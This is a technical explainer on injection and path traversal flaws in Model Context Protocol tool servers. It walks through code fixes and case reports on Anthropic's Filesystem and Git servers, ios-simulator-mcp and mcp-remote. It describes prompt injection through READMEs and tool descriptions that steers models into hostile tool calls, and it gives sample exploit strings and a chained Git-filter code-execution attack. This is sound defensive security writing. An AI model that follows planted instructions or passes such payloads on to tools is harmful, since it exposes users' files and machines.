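# Injection and Path Traversal Vulnerabilities in Language Model Tools

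## How a model's tool call reaches long-known software flaws

A language model produces text, so it needs a tool to read a file, query a database or run a command. A tool is an outside program that accepts a request in a fixed format, carries it out and returns the result as text. The tool integration is the code that joins the model to the tool, from the parser that reads the model's request to the connector that carries it out.

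Many tool integrations contain injection or path traversal flaws, which programmers have known about for decades. In injection, a program interprets input meant as data as part of a command, query or piece of code. In path traversal, a supplied file path leads outside the directory in which a program should stay. Neither depends on AI. A web form that pastes a visitor's text into a database query has the same fault as a tool that pastes a model's text into one. The difference is that a model writes the arguments of a tool call after reading the user's request and, often, documents, web pages and messages that strangers wrote.

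Much of the published evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that model applications use to find and call tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, when developers often had to write a separate connector for every data source. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Anthropic donated it to a fund under the Linux Foundation that December.

### One call, from request to result

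Suppose that a user asks an assistant to summarise the notes from Tuesday's meeting, and that the assistant has a tool for reading notes. (The tool is invented, and serves as the example throughout.) The application first needs to know which tools exist. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that covers them, it sends the tool's server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the arguments and their types. For the notes tool the reply might contain this:

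```json
{
  "name": "read_note",
  "description": "Read a text file from the user's notes folder",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

The application places this definition in the model's context, next to the user's request. The model then writes a piece of structured text that gives the tool's name and a value for each argument. An orchestrator, the part of the application that watches the model's output for such text, parses it and forwards it to the right server as a `tools/call` request:

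```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_note",
    "arguments": { "path": "tuesday.txt" }
  }
}
```

On the server, a function called the tool handler receives the value of `path` and opens the file. The file's contents return by the same route to the model's context, where the model may use them to answer the user or write another call.

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) condenses the sequence into a chain: input → M → C → H → T → output, where M is the model, C the call, H the orchestrator and T the tool. The call C consists of a tool's name and a set of argument names with their values, with no record of where each value came from. The handler receives the same string `tuesday.txt` whether it came from the user, a guess by the model, or a line in a document that the model read two steps earlier.

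### Local servers and network servers

MCP defines three roles. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It holds the conversation, exchanges messages with the model and controls permissions. A server is a program that offers tools. The host connects to each server through a separate component called a client.

Two design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) bear on security: servers should be extremely easy to build, and a server should not be able to read the whole conversation. The second principle protects the user's privacy, but it also means that a handler that receives a strange path usually cannot compare it with what the user asked for.

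Servers come in two forms. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches a local server as a subprocess, and the two exchange messages, one per line, over the standard input and output streams that every operating system gives a program. A stranger on the network can't access that channel. But the server runs on the user's machine with the same privileges as the client, so a file tool that reaches outside its folder can get into the user's other files.

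A network server is an independent process that answers many clients at a single web address. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) defines this kind of server, which receives each message as an HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser sends when it submits a form. The protocol's documentation contrasts a filesystem server that Claude Desktop launches locally with the server that the error-monitoring service Sentry runs on its own platform. A flaw in a server like Sentry's endangers the operator's machines and perhaps other customers' data, but not the caller's disk.

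A developer can run an HTTP server on a personal computer to accept connections from programs on the same machine. A hostile website may still reach that server through DNS rebinding. The attacker's domain name first points to the attacker's site and then, once the page has loaded, to the visitor's own machine, so the browser treats the local server as part of the site. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires HTTP servers to check the header that names the site a request came from. It only recommends that they authenticate every connection and that local servers accept connections only from the same machine.

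### What a schema check establishes

Before the handler acts, software can check the call against the input schema, for example to confirm that `path` is present and is a string. This catches malformed calls but is easily mistaken for a safety check. Every file path is a string, whether it leads to the meeting notes or to a private key. *AI Security*, from the security company Tenable, reproduces the definition of a web-fetching tool whose schema requires one argument, `url`, of type string. An internal server's address meets that requirement as well as a public one does. Ananto and colleagues note that two arguments of the same type, such as a database query and a web address, can need entirely different checks. An argument that has passed the schema check therefore remains untrusted.

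A schema can restrict an argument's value as well as its type. It can list the permitted values, which is enough for an argument such as a unit of temperature, or use a pattern to exclude certain characters. But no schema can determine where a path leads on a particular disk, which depends on the folders and links there, or which machine a domain name will point to at the moment of the request. Code on the server has to check these. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers "MUST" validate all tool inputs, but the specification has no means of enforcing this. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) observe in *VIPER-MCP* that the protocol standardises the format of a call without enforcing preconditions on its meaning or limits on privilege, which leaves each argument's safety to whoever wrote the handler.

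### Sinks, taint flows and six types of flaw

A sink is an operation where hostile input does harm. Sun and colleagues, who built a system to find flaws in MCP servers, list three groups of sinks: functions that run shell commands, functions that send web requests, and functions that open files. The handler's arguments are the sources. A taint flow is a route through the program by which outside input reaches a sink without an adequate check. A handler that takes a file name and runs a shell command has a taint flow between the two only if the file name reaches the command without being made safe on the way.

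The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of numbered weakness types, six of which cover most of what goes wrong in tool handlers.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Example in a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A supplied path leads outside the permitted directory | A note reader opens a file in the neighbouring folder |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | A shell reads part of the input as a command of its own | An image converter pastes a file name into a shell command, and the shell runs the second half of the name |
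| Argument injection (CWE-88) | The input becomes an extra option for a program that the developer meant to run | A version-control tool passes on a branch name that begins with a dash, and the program takes it for a setting |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | Part of the input changes the structure of a database query | A customer lookup pastes a surname into a query, which then returns every customer |
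| Code injection (CWE-94) | The program evaluates the input as source code | A calculator evaluates a "formula" that opens a file |
| Server-side request forgery, SSRF (CWE-918) | A caller makes the server send requests to addresses that the caller could not reach | A page fetcher retrieves an administration page from inside a company's network |

Fixing command injection (CWE-78) can leave argument injection (CWE-88) in place. A shell is a program that reads a line of text and works out which commands it contains, so certain punctuation marks in a file name can end one command and begin another. The usual fix is to bypass the shell and give the operating system a list of the program to run and each argument as a separate item, so that punctuation in an argument can no longer start a new command. But the program still interprets its own arguments, and many programs treat anything that begins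 with a dash as an option. Some options write files or start other programs. A handler can keep a value from being read as an option by rejecting values that begin with a dash or by marking where the options end.

The standard remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The developer fixes the query's structure in advance, and the database receives each input, such as a surname, separately as a value that it never parses as SQL. Code injection has no equivalent remedy except to stop evaluating input as code. A calculator, for example, should parse arithmetic and reject everything else.

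In path traversal and SSRF, the handler correctly treats the input as a path or an address, but it leads somewhere the caller should not have access to. Unlike in injection, no data is mistaken for an instruction, so stripping out special characters does little good. The handler has to work out the destination and then decide whether to allow it.

### A worked example

Consider the handler behind `read_note`. The notes live in `/srv/notes`. Its author knows about path traversal and has added a check:

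```python
NOTES = "/srv/notes"

def read_note(path):
    full = NOTES + "/" + path
    if not full.startswith(NOTES):
        raise ValueError("outside the notes folder")
    return open(full).read()
```

For `tuesday.txt`, the handler opens `/srv/notes/tuesday.txt`, as intended. If the argument is `../private/example.txt`, the joined string is `/srv/notes/../private/example.txt`, which passes the check because it begins with `/srv/notes`. But two dots in a file path mean "go up one folder", so the operating system opens `/srv/private/example.txt`. The check can never fail, because the line above it adds the required prefix.

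A partial fix is to resolve the dots before comparing the strings. That stops the path above but lets through `../notes-old/example.txt`, since `/srv/notes-old` also begins with `/srv/notes`. Another common fix is to refuse any argument that contains `..`. This misses symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that point to a file in another. It also fails if the tool joins paths with a function such as Python's `os.path.join`, which discards the folder when the second part is a complete path from the top of the disk.

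A sound version works out the real destination and then compares whole folder names:

```python
from pathlib import Path

NOTES = Path("/srv/notes").resolve()

def read_note(path):
    full = (NOTES / path).resolve()
    if not full.is_relative_to(NOTES):
        raise ValueError("outside the notes folder")
    return full.read_text()
```

Here `resolve` removes the dots and follows the links, a step called canonicalisation, and `is_relative_to` accepts a path only if it lies inside the notes folder. An attacker who can also create links in the folder could still defeat this protection by swapping in a link between the check and the read, so careful developers also use the operating system to restrict the process to the files it needs.

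Given the hostile path, the faulty version returns the contents of a file, just as it does when it works correctly. Ananto and colleagues point out that testing tools that rely on crashes to detect faults miss this kind, because the program does not crash.

### Three routes to the same flaw

None of this settles who supplies the hostile path. There are three main possibilities, and they make very different demands on an attacker.

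An attacker who can reach a server over the network may send the tool call directly. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a tutorial from a company that makes web-testing software, describes an MCP server as a web API that accepts requests from any client, not only from AI assistants. The attacker writes the arguments, so no model can misread or refuse them, and the tool definitions help by listing every field. Pluto Security's *Vicious Circle* recounts an audit of the MCP server of CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. The auditors read each tool's input schema as an attacker would read a web form, then traced where each field ended up. The attacker needs only a connection to the server and, if the server demands credentials, ones it accepts. This is the ordinary situation in web security, so experience with web applications should carry over fairly well.

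In prompt injection, an attacker acts indirectly, placing text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Source files, build logs, public bug reports and the results of earlier tool calls can all carry such text. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also includes tool descriptions, which are free text that the protocol does not validate. Snyk Labs, the research arm of a software security company, has described how prompt injection combines with an implementation flaw in a tool. Either problem may be minor on its own. A carelessly written file handler on a local server matters little while only the machine's owner can supply the path, and a misled model can do only limited damage if every handler checks its arguments.

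This route has more steps, and each can fail. The model has to read the planted text, treat it as a request, select the vulnerable tool and copy the hostile value unchanged into the right argument. Sun and colleagues ran into several of these problems when they tried to confirm a flaw in bytebot, an open-source agent with 16 tools. The model could choose a similar tool without the flaw, and its built-in safeguards could lead it to rewrite an openly malicious value. A user may also stop the call. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that users be able to deny any call and that the client show them the arguments first, but clients may not follow these recommendations, and users can easily approve a path containing two dots by mistake. Still, a flaw in the code leads to a successful attack less predictably by this route than when an attacker calls the tool directly.

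The third possibility is that a malicious server attacks the client that connects to it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how this can happen during login, when the server tells the client which web addresses to use. If the client fetches those addresses without checking them, the server can direct it to machines on the client's internal network, which is SSRF with the client as the victim. If the client opens the login page by pasting the address into a shell command, the server can inject a command. Shen and colleagues cite a real instance, CVE-2025-6514, in mcp-remote, a package that connects MCP clients to remote servers. The model doesn't need to write a tool call for the attack to work. This route matters mainly for remote servers, because a malicious local server already runs on the user's machine and can do harm without exploiting a flaw.

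### Flaws and designed powers

Some tools are designed to do dangerous things. A shell tool runs whatever command it receives, so it is working as intended even when the command is destructive. The Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a tool named `execute_sql`, whose `query` argument it describes as "The SQL query to execute". Passing SQL to such a tool is not SQL injection, because the tool is meant to run it. Sun and colleagues likewise do not count tools designed for privileged operations as vulnerable in their search.

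Powers that a tool has by design can still be dangerous. An attacker who steers a model into calling a shell tool may do more harm than one who finds a path traversal in a note reader. A flaw gives the caller a power that nobody meant to grant, and the developer can fix it in the code. But better input checks cannot help a tool whose job is to accept every command, so the operator has to limit what the tool can do, for instance with a confined process, a read-only database account, or a confirmation step.

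Whether a behavior counts as a flaw depends on what the tool is described as doing. The flaw in bytebot was in a file-writing tool that inserted the file path into a shell command run with administrator rights. A user who allows a program to write files has not also allowed it to run commands. A tool that accepts SQL by design can also have a flaw if its operators rely on it to prevent changes to the data. Datadog Security Labs reported a vulnerability in the reference MCP server for Postgres that allowed arbitrary SQL statements, and advised against using the server with any database where writes should be prevented. If a tool's description is vague, two competent reviewers may classify it differently and so report different totals for the same code.

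### CVE records and CVSS scores

Confirmed flaws in published software often receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies a public record of one vulnerability in one product. For example, CVE-2025-66335 is a SQL injection in the MCP server for the Apache Doris database. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, found it while reviewing official MCP servers. The same mistake in another product would receive a different CVE number but have the same CWE number, which identifies the type of mistake. A server with no CVEs may be sound, or it may not have been examined for flaws.

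Many records also include a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The base score combines how an attacker can reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges or user actions it requires, and how badly it damages the system's secrecy, integrity or availability. It measures severity, not the likelihood of an attack. The mcp-remote flaw scored 9.6 because a user who connects to a hostile server can lose control of the machine. The calculation does not include how many users connect to such servers.

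Tool calls make a vulnerability's severity a little harder to score. Anyone on the internet may be able to exploit a path traversal flaw if the server listens on the network, while an attacker may be able to reach the same flaw only through planted text if the server runs locally. The base score does not account for the chance that a model will pass a hostile value along unchanged. A scorer must also decide whether a user who asks an assistant to read a poisoned document has taken part in the attack.

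## Case reports of file and Git tools leaving their permitted directory

Until July 2025, Anthropic's reference Filesystem server contained nearly the same mistake as the invented note reader in the worked example. Reference servers show developers how to use MCP, and people also run them unmodified. The Git server, another reference server, needed fixes in 2025 and again in 2026 because tool calls could reach outside the repository its user had chosen. Both servers' source code is public, so for most of these flaws it is clear which check was wrong or missing.

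### How a program keeps to one directory

The corrected note reader canonicalised each path, resolving its dot segments and symbolic links, and then compared whole folder names. A program that does both can still open a file outside the permitted directory if it checks the canonical path but opens the original one. The check also protects only the arguments it is applied to, and many tools take several arguments that can lead to a file.

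Even two canonical paths can be hard to compare, because whether two names refer to the same file depends on the file system. On Apple's file system, `paßwd` and `passwd` can refer to one file. According to Cybernews' *Hackers can overwrite sensitive files on macOS using a filename trick*, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University warned that several archive and packaging tools treat such spellings as different, so a file on a tool's forbidden list can get past the check under its other spelling. The mistake does the most damage in tools that list forbidden files, since a tool that lists allowed files will usually refuse a spelling it doesn't recognise.

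### The Filesystem server

The Filesystem server reads and writes files, creates directories and lists their contents. The user specifies the allowed directories when starting the server, which is supposed to refuse access to anything outside them. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for the security company Cymulate, describes two ways to bypass this restriction. Beber reported both to Anthropic on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released a fix on 1 July.

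The containment bypass, CVE-2025-53110, arose because the server resolved any `..` in the requested path and then checked only whether the resulting text began with the path of an allowed directory. If the user had allowed `/private/tmp/allow_dir`, the server also accepted `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`, a separate folder beside it. The flaw is limited because an attacker needs a way to make the model call the tool, and a folder worth reading whose name begins with the allowed folder's name. However, pairs such as `project` and `project-old` are fairly common on developers' disks.

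The symlink bypass, CVE-2025-53109, is stranger, because the server did look for symbolic links and did detect the bad ones. In simplified form, its check worked like this:

```python
def validate(path):
    try:
        real = follow_links(path)
        if not allowed(real):
            raise AccessDenied
        return real
    except Exception:
        if not allowed(follow_links(parent(path))):
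            raise AccessDenied
        return path
```

The second half handles new files. `follow_links` fails on a file that does not exist yet, so the server checks the parent folder instead. But the `except` line catches every error, including the refusal raised by the first half. Suppose a link in an allowed folder points to `/etc/sudoers`, the file that determines who may act as administrator. The first half finds the real destination and refuses it. The second half catches the refusal, checks the folder that holds the link, which is allowed, and returns the link's own path. When the server opens that path, the operating system follows the link to `/etc/sudoers`. Catching only the error for a missing file would have preserved the refusal.

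In Beber's demonstration, the attacker already had an account with few privileges on the machine. The attacker created a folder beside the allowed one in the shared temporary directory, where any user can create folders, and put the symbolic link in it. The attacker then prompted a copy of Claude that ran on behalf of a more privileged user. None of the server operations that Beber lists creates a symbolic link, so a remote attacker would have to get one onto the disk another way, such as in a repository or archive that the user downloads.

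Once the link was in place, it could be used to write files as well as read them. Beber used the server to write a launch agent, a settings file that tells macOS to start a program when the user logs in, and the Calculator opened at the next login. During the tests, after Claude had already entered a directory outside its permitted ones, it wrote that the directory was not on its allowed list and that this might be a security vulnerability.

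OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) for the containment bypass and OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) for the symlink bypass give identical ratings on every component of CVSS version 4, for a score of 7.3 each. Yet the containment bypass reaches only folders with similar names, while the symlink bypass reaches any file that the server's account can open. Users need version 2025.7.1 or later to fix both.

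### The Git server

Git is a version-control program that records successive versions of the files in a folder, called a repository, and keeps the history and settings in a subfolder named `.git`. Anthropic's Git server gives a model tools for common Git operations, such as showing what has changed (`git_diff`), staging files for the next recorded version (`git_add`) and recording that version (`git_commit`). The `--repository` option, which the user sets when starting the server, is meant to restrict all these tools to one repository.

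In *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*, Cyata, which sells security software for AI agents, reports that it read the server's code and found that nothing enforced the restriction. Every tool call included an argument named `repo_path`, and the server opened whatever repository it named without comparing it to the user's setting, a flaw now listed as CVE-2025-68145. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68145 Detail*, the fix resolves both the configured repository and the requested path, following any links, before checking that the requested path is inside the configured repository.

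The missing comparison exposed only folders that were already repositories. A second flaw, CVE-2025-68143, removed that limit. The tool `git_init`, which creates a new repository, accepted any folder that the server process could reach. An attacker could turn the folder where a user keeps login keys into a repository, and other Git tools could then load its contents into the model's context. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), the maintainers removed the tool in version 2025.9.25 because they intended the server only for existing repositories. The stolen text ends up with the model, Cyata notes, so the attacker needs another step to retrieve it.

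CVE-2025-68144 is an argument injection vulnerability. The server passed the `target` argument of `git_diff`, meant to name a version for comparison, straight to the Git program, so an attacker could supply the option that writes the comparison to a file they chose. The comparison was usually empty, so the attacker could erase a file's contents but not choose what replaced them. The Hacker News (2026) lists the same fault in `git_checkout`.

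An attacker can exploit all three flaws through prompt injection, for example by placing instructions in a project's README file. Cyata showed that the server's code would carry out a malicious tool call, but did not report how often models would make one.

The repair took almost six months. Cyata reported the unchecked path and `git_init` on 24 June 2025, and the report was labelled "informative" a day later. On 6 July Cyata sent a second report with the argument injection and a way to run code. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it in September, committed the remaining fixes on 17 December and released them in version 2025.12.18. The unchecked path was the same flaw throughout, but it probably looked minor until Cyata demonstrated serious harm.

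The December check covered `repo_path` but not `files`, the argument that lists the files for `git_add` to stage. NVD's *CVE-2026-27735 Detail* attributes the flaw to the server's use of a function from the Python library GitPython instead of Git's own command. Git's command refuses files outside the repository, but the library function accepted relative paths containing `../`. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to get the model to stage a file that the server could read, such as a private key. A commit could then expose the file's contents to anyone who received the repository. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.14.

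A further fix reportedly came on 28 October 2026. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out of its --repository* (rulestack, 2026) summarises an advisory about a folder inside the permitted repository that contains a `.git` file pointing elsewhere. Tool calls could then read and change a repository outside the boundary. This developer's second-hand account deserves less confidence than the CVE records, but it fits how Git works. `.git` is normally a folder, but it can also be a small text file that gives the location of the real one. Canonicalisation resolves the file system's links but does not follow this pointer. The nested folder passes the check because it is inside the permitted repository, and Git then reads the text file and operates on the other repository.

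According to rulestack, the project's instructions start the server with the launcher `uvx` without specifying a version, so users who copied them can't tell from the configuration whether they are running the fixed version.

### Why the scores disagree

The published scores for the Git server depend heavily on which version of CVSS the scorer used.

| Flaw | Argument without an adequate check | CVSS v3 | CVSS v4 | Fixed in |
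|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Location of the new repository in `git_init` | 8.8 | 6.5 | 2025.9.25 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | `target` in `git_diff` | 7.1 | 6.3 | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | `repo_path` in calls to the server | 8.1 | 6.4 | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2026-27735 | `files` in `git_add` | 6.5 | 6.4 | 2026.1.14 |

The middle two pairs of scores in the table follow the vulnerability databases. Intruder gives 7.1 and 6.3 for the argument injection. For the missing path comparison, GitLab gives 8.1 and OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) gives 6.4. The Hacker News swaps these two pairs. The scores for `git_add` come from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

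Version 4 separates harm to the vulnerable program from harm to other systems, which raises the score less. For the missing path comparison, the scorer recorded no harm to the Git server and serious harm to the secrecy and integrity of other systems, which gives a score of 6.4. The version 3 score of 8.1 counts the same harm directly. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) lists a third score, 9.1, which differs from GitLab's 8.1 only in assuming that the attack works without any action by a user.

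OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) records an argument injection in a different program, git-mcp-server, whose tools for viewing history and changes could be exploited through the same Git option that writes to a file. It scored 8.7 under version 4, against 6.3 for the flaw in Anthropic's server, because the scorer assumed no user involvement and counted the overwritten file as harm to the vulnerable program. Ranking repairs by score would therefore give two very similar mistakes quite different priorities.

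### The Git and Filesystem servers combined

Cyata wanted to know whether an attacker could use the Git server's flaws to take control of the machine. The obstacle was that the server had no tool for writing attacker-chosen contents to a file, but the Filesystem server and many AI code editors have one.

Some repository settings name commands that Git runs during ordinary operations. Cyata first considered hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at set moments, but the operating system runs a script file directly only if it is marked as executable, and neither the Filesystem server nor the editors set that mark. Filters, which transform a file's contents when Git stages or retrieves it, don't have this requirement because Git passes their commands to a shell. In Cyata's attack, the Git server created a repository in a folder where the Filesystem server could write, the Filesystem server added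 a filter to the repository's settings, and the Git server then staged a file, which caused Git to run the attacker's command.

A reviewer who looked only at the Filesystem server would see it write text files in a folder where its user allows writing. Its code doesn't treat a file named `config` as dangerous, and for most programs it isn't. A reviewer of the Git server might object to `git_init` but would see nothing odd in staging a file, since filters are a documented feature that some projects rely on. The danger is that one server can write settings that the other will apply. To find it, a reviewer has to list which files each tool treats as instructions and which other tools can change them. Cyata recommends auditing the servers that run together, but the person who combines them is often a user who edits a configuration file and has reviewed neither server.

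Removing `git_init` took away the step in which the attacker creates a repository, but it did not change how Git filters work. The conditions for the attack remain if a user gives the file tool write access to an existing repository, including its `.git` folder, and lets the Git tool operate on the same repository.

### What the repeated repairs show

Between September 2025 and October 2026, the maintainers fixed five flaws in the Git server's boundary, counting the nested `.git` file. The path comparison of December 2025 canonicalised both sides and was sound for the argument it covered, but the later flaws lay in another argument and in a pointer that only Git interprets. To keep the promise to users that the model will stay in the repository, the code has to enforce it separately for every argument of every tool and for every way that Git can move from one location to another.

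GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) found the same pattern in other coding tools. DeepSeek-Reasonix Studio is a desktop Git client for developers who work with AI assistants. Its developers had blocked four of the ways in which a repository's settings can make Git run a command, but a comment in their code noted that they had left another, the filter, open. GitLab's researchers showed that viewing a file's changes could run an attacker's command through the filter. They observed that fixes to each coding agent tend to block only the route used in that agent's last incident. A list of forbidden settings cannot easily cover filters, because a repository can give its filter any name. The attack works only if the hostile settings reach the developer's disk, and an ordinary clone over the network does not copy local settings.

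Inexperience with security does not fully explain these flaws either. Git dates from 2005 and has had far more scrutiny than any MCP server, yet its developers are still correcting how it handles paths. Help Net Security's *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (2026) describes one flaw in which a very long path passed Git's safety checks under one name but was written to disk under a shorter one. An attacker could use this mismatch to replace a `.git` file with a symbolic link to a folder of malicious settings. Another flaw let a hostile server make Git write outside the directory where it keeps its references. An MCP server that calls Git is exposed to such flaws as well as those in its own code.

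These cases are better evidence of how tools escape their permitted directory than of how the Git server compares with others. They show that competent maintainers can fix a path check correctly and still leave another way out of the directory. The number of repairs is less useful for comparing servers because a published CVE leads researchers to look for related mistakes, and a reference server from a well-known company attracts more researchers than most.

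### What a sandbox adds

All the checks so far run inside the program they are meant to restrain, so they block only the escape routes its developer thought of. In an operating system sandbox, the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls which files a process may open, regardless of the process's own checks. An operator can run the server under a separate user account with access to one folder, or in a container where only that folder exists. On Linux, a program can also use the Landlock feature to give up access to everything outside the folders it lists.

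The kernel checks access when the process opens the file, after following every `..` and every link. This closes the gap between check and read that remained in the corrected note reader, and developers don't have to anticipate every route out of the directory. If the Git server's sandbox contains only one repository, a hostile `repo_path`, a relative path in `files` and a `.git` file that points elsewhere all lead to places the process cannot open. A sandbox that exposed only the allowed directory would also have stopped both of Beber's escapes from the Filesystem server.

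Beber recommends running every service with the fewest privileges it needs. Running the local server under an ordinary account would have kept `/etc/sudoers` out of reach, but not the user's login keys, browser data and launch agents. To protect the user's files as well, the server must have less access than the user's own account.

A sandbox also cannot block hostile operations inside the permitted folder without blocking legitimate ones. Even in a sandbox, the argument injection in `git_diff` could have emptied any source file in the repository. The command in Cyata's combined attack would still run, but with access only to the sandbox's files and whatever network access the operator had left open.

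Settings that an attacker plants in a repository are harder to contain because they stay on the disk after the model has finished. If the developer later runs Git in the same folder from an ordinary terminal, outside the sandbox, Git reads those settings and runs the attacker's command with the developer's full privileges. Few editing tasks need to write to `.git` folders, so an operator can reduce this danger by denying the file tool write access to them.

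## Case reports of command and SQL injection through tool arguments

Many tools are thin wrappers around a command-line program or a database. Their handlers turn the arguments of a tool call into a command or query, and the easiest way is to paste the values into a string. Nothing in that string marks which parts the developer wrote and which came from the caller, so the shell or database cannot separate them.

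### How pasted text becomes an instruction

Snyk, a software security company, demonstrated the problem in the code editor Cursor with a tool that looks up JavaScript packages. The handler pasted the package's name onto the end of the command `npm view`. A question about a package called `react; touch /tmp/hi` therefore produced this line:

```
npm view react; touch /tmp/hi
```

A semicolon ends a command, so the shell looked up `react` and then ran a second command, which created an empty file. An attacker could have put any other command there.

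The tool ran on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser, which offers a safer function for the same job:

```js
exec(`npm view ${name}`)           // a shell parses the whole line
execFile("npm", ["view", name])    // no shell; name stays one argument
```

The second form uses an argument array, which bypasses the shell, so the semicolon is only an odd character in a package name.

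An argument array does not prevent argument injection, as the `git_diff` flaw in Anthropic's Git server showed. Many programs treat a bare `--` as the end of the options, so a handler can place it before any value from the caller. If callers need some options, the developer can offer a fixed list, such as "short" or "long" output, and map each choice to a hard-coded option. But if the program's normal function is dangerous, such as opening any address it receives, the handler also has to check the value.

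The counterpart for a database is the parameterised query, which the second of these two Python customer lookups uses:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '" + name + "'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = %s", (name,))
```

Suppose the surname is `x' OR 'a' = 'a`. In the first version, the quotation mark after `x` closes the surname, and the rest becomes a condition that is always true, so the query returns every customer. In the second, the database treats the whole string as a value and searches for a customer with that exact surname.

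Placeholders such as `%s` usually work only for values. They cannot replace the name of a table or database, so a handler that accepts such a name has to check it against a list of permitted names. A parameterised query can also be valid but unauthorised. If a handler looks up orders by number, a customer who supplies someone else's order number will get that person's order unless the query or the database also checks who is asking.

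### A screen-tapping tool that ran shell commands

ios-simulator-mcp is an MCP server that lets a model operate Apple's iPhone simulator, which developers use to test apps on a Mac. Its `ui_tap` tool taps the simulated screen at a chosen point. CIRCL's *GHSA-6F6R-M9PV-67JW* (2025), a copy of the advisory for CVE-2025-52573, reproduces the tool's faulty handler. The handler pasted the two coordinates, the length of the press and the simulated device's identifier into a single command and ran it with `exec`.

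Setting the press duration to `1; touch /tmp/example; #` was enough to exploit the vulnerability. The first semicolon ended the tapping command, `touch /tmp/example` created a file, and the `#` made the shell ignore the coordinates that followed.

The advisory lists all four arguments as injectable, but the coordinates were much harder to exploit than the other two. The input schema declared them as numbers, and a number cannot contain a semicolon. Liran Tal, who found the flaw, acknowledges in Node.js Security's *Critical Command Injection Flaw in iOS Simulator MCP Server Exposes Development Environments* that an attacker would first have to bypass that check. The duration should also have been a number, but the schema declared it as free text. This is a rare case in which a stricter schema would have stopped an injection, although the shell call would still have been vulnerable through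 any other free-text argument.

*iOS Simulator MCP v1.3.3*, by the project's maintainer, joshuayoes, describes the repair of 20 June 2025, which covered eight tools, including those for typing text and recording video. The maintainer replaced `exec` with `execFile`, required device identifiers to match a pattern, and placed `--` before the values. Together, these changes guard against unwanted options as well as unwanted commands.

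INCIBE's *CVE-2025-52573* (2025) classifies the flaw as CWE-78, and Wiz's *CVE-2025-52573* gives it a CVSS version 3 score of 6.0, a medium rating. The score assumes a difficult local attack that requires user interaction and seriously harms integrity and availability but not confidentiality. Assuming no loss of confidentiality is hard to defend, because an attacker who can run commands can also read files, and Tal describes how one could steal signing certificates and source code. But rating that loss as high would raise the score only to 6.7, because the score is low mainly due to the difficulty of the attack.

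An attacker who relies on prompt injection does face that difficulty, since the model would have to pass on a "duration" that contains a shell command. Tal illustrates such an attack with a screenshot from Cursor but does not report how often models comply.

### A login address that attacked the client

The mcp-remote package lets applications that support only local MCP servers use remote ones. Its command injection vulnerability, CVE-2025-6514, can be exploited without a language model because a malicious server supplies the hostile text. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), by JFrog, the software security company that found the flaw, traces the attack through the login process.

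The user adds the remote server's address to the application's settings. When mcp-remote connects, the server replies that the user must log in. mcp-remote then requests the login page's address from the server and passes it to `open`, a package that opens addresses in the user's browser.

On Windows, `open` pasted the address into a command for PowerShell, one of the system's shells:

```
Start "address from the server"
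```

PowerShell evaluates anything inside `$(...)` as a command, even inside double quotes, so an address containing `$(calc.exe)` started the Calculator. The `open` package encoded the whole command before passing it on, but this gave no protection because PowerShell decoded the command before interpreting it.

At first the researchers could start programs but not give them arguments, because the login code parsed the address as a URL before calling `open`, and the parser turned each space into `%20`. This protection was accidental, and they eventually found that the parser did not encode spaces if the address began with an invented scheme (the part before the colon, normally `https`). They could then run any command they liked.

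An argument array does not prevent every attack on macOS and Linux. There, `open` starts the system's program for opening addresses, without a shell, so `$(...)` has no effect. But that program also opens files, and JFrog found that a server could use a `file:` address to run a program, with limited control over its arguments. Accepting only web addresses would prevent this attack, but it would not have been enough on Windows, where the attacker could put `$(calc.exe)` in the host name of an ordinary web address.

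The mistake was also hard to see in mcp-remote's own code. The relevant line passed an address to `open`, and the shell call was inside that package, so a reviewer who searched mcp-remote for shell calls could easily have missed it.

An attacker could exploit the flaw by controlling a server that the user connected to, or by intercepting the connection from the user's local network if the server's address began with `http`, which is unencrypted. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 were vulnerable, and version 0.1.16 contains the fix. JFrog calls this the first full takeover of a client's operating system by an untrusted remote MCP server in a real-world scenario, based on its own demonstration. *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), MITRE's official record, listed no known exploitation on the day JFrog published the flaw.

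### Queries written by the model

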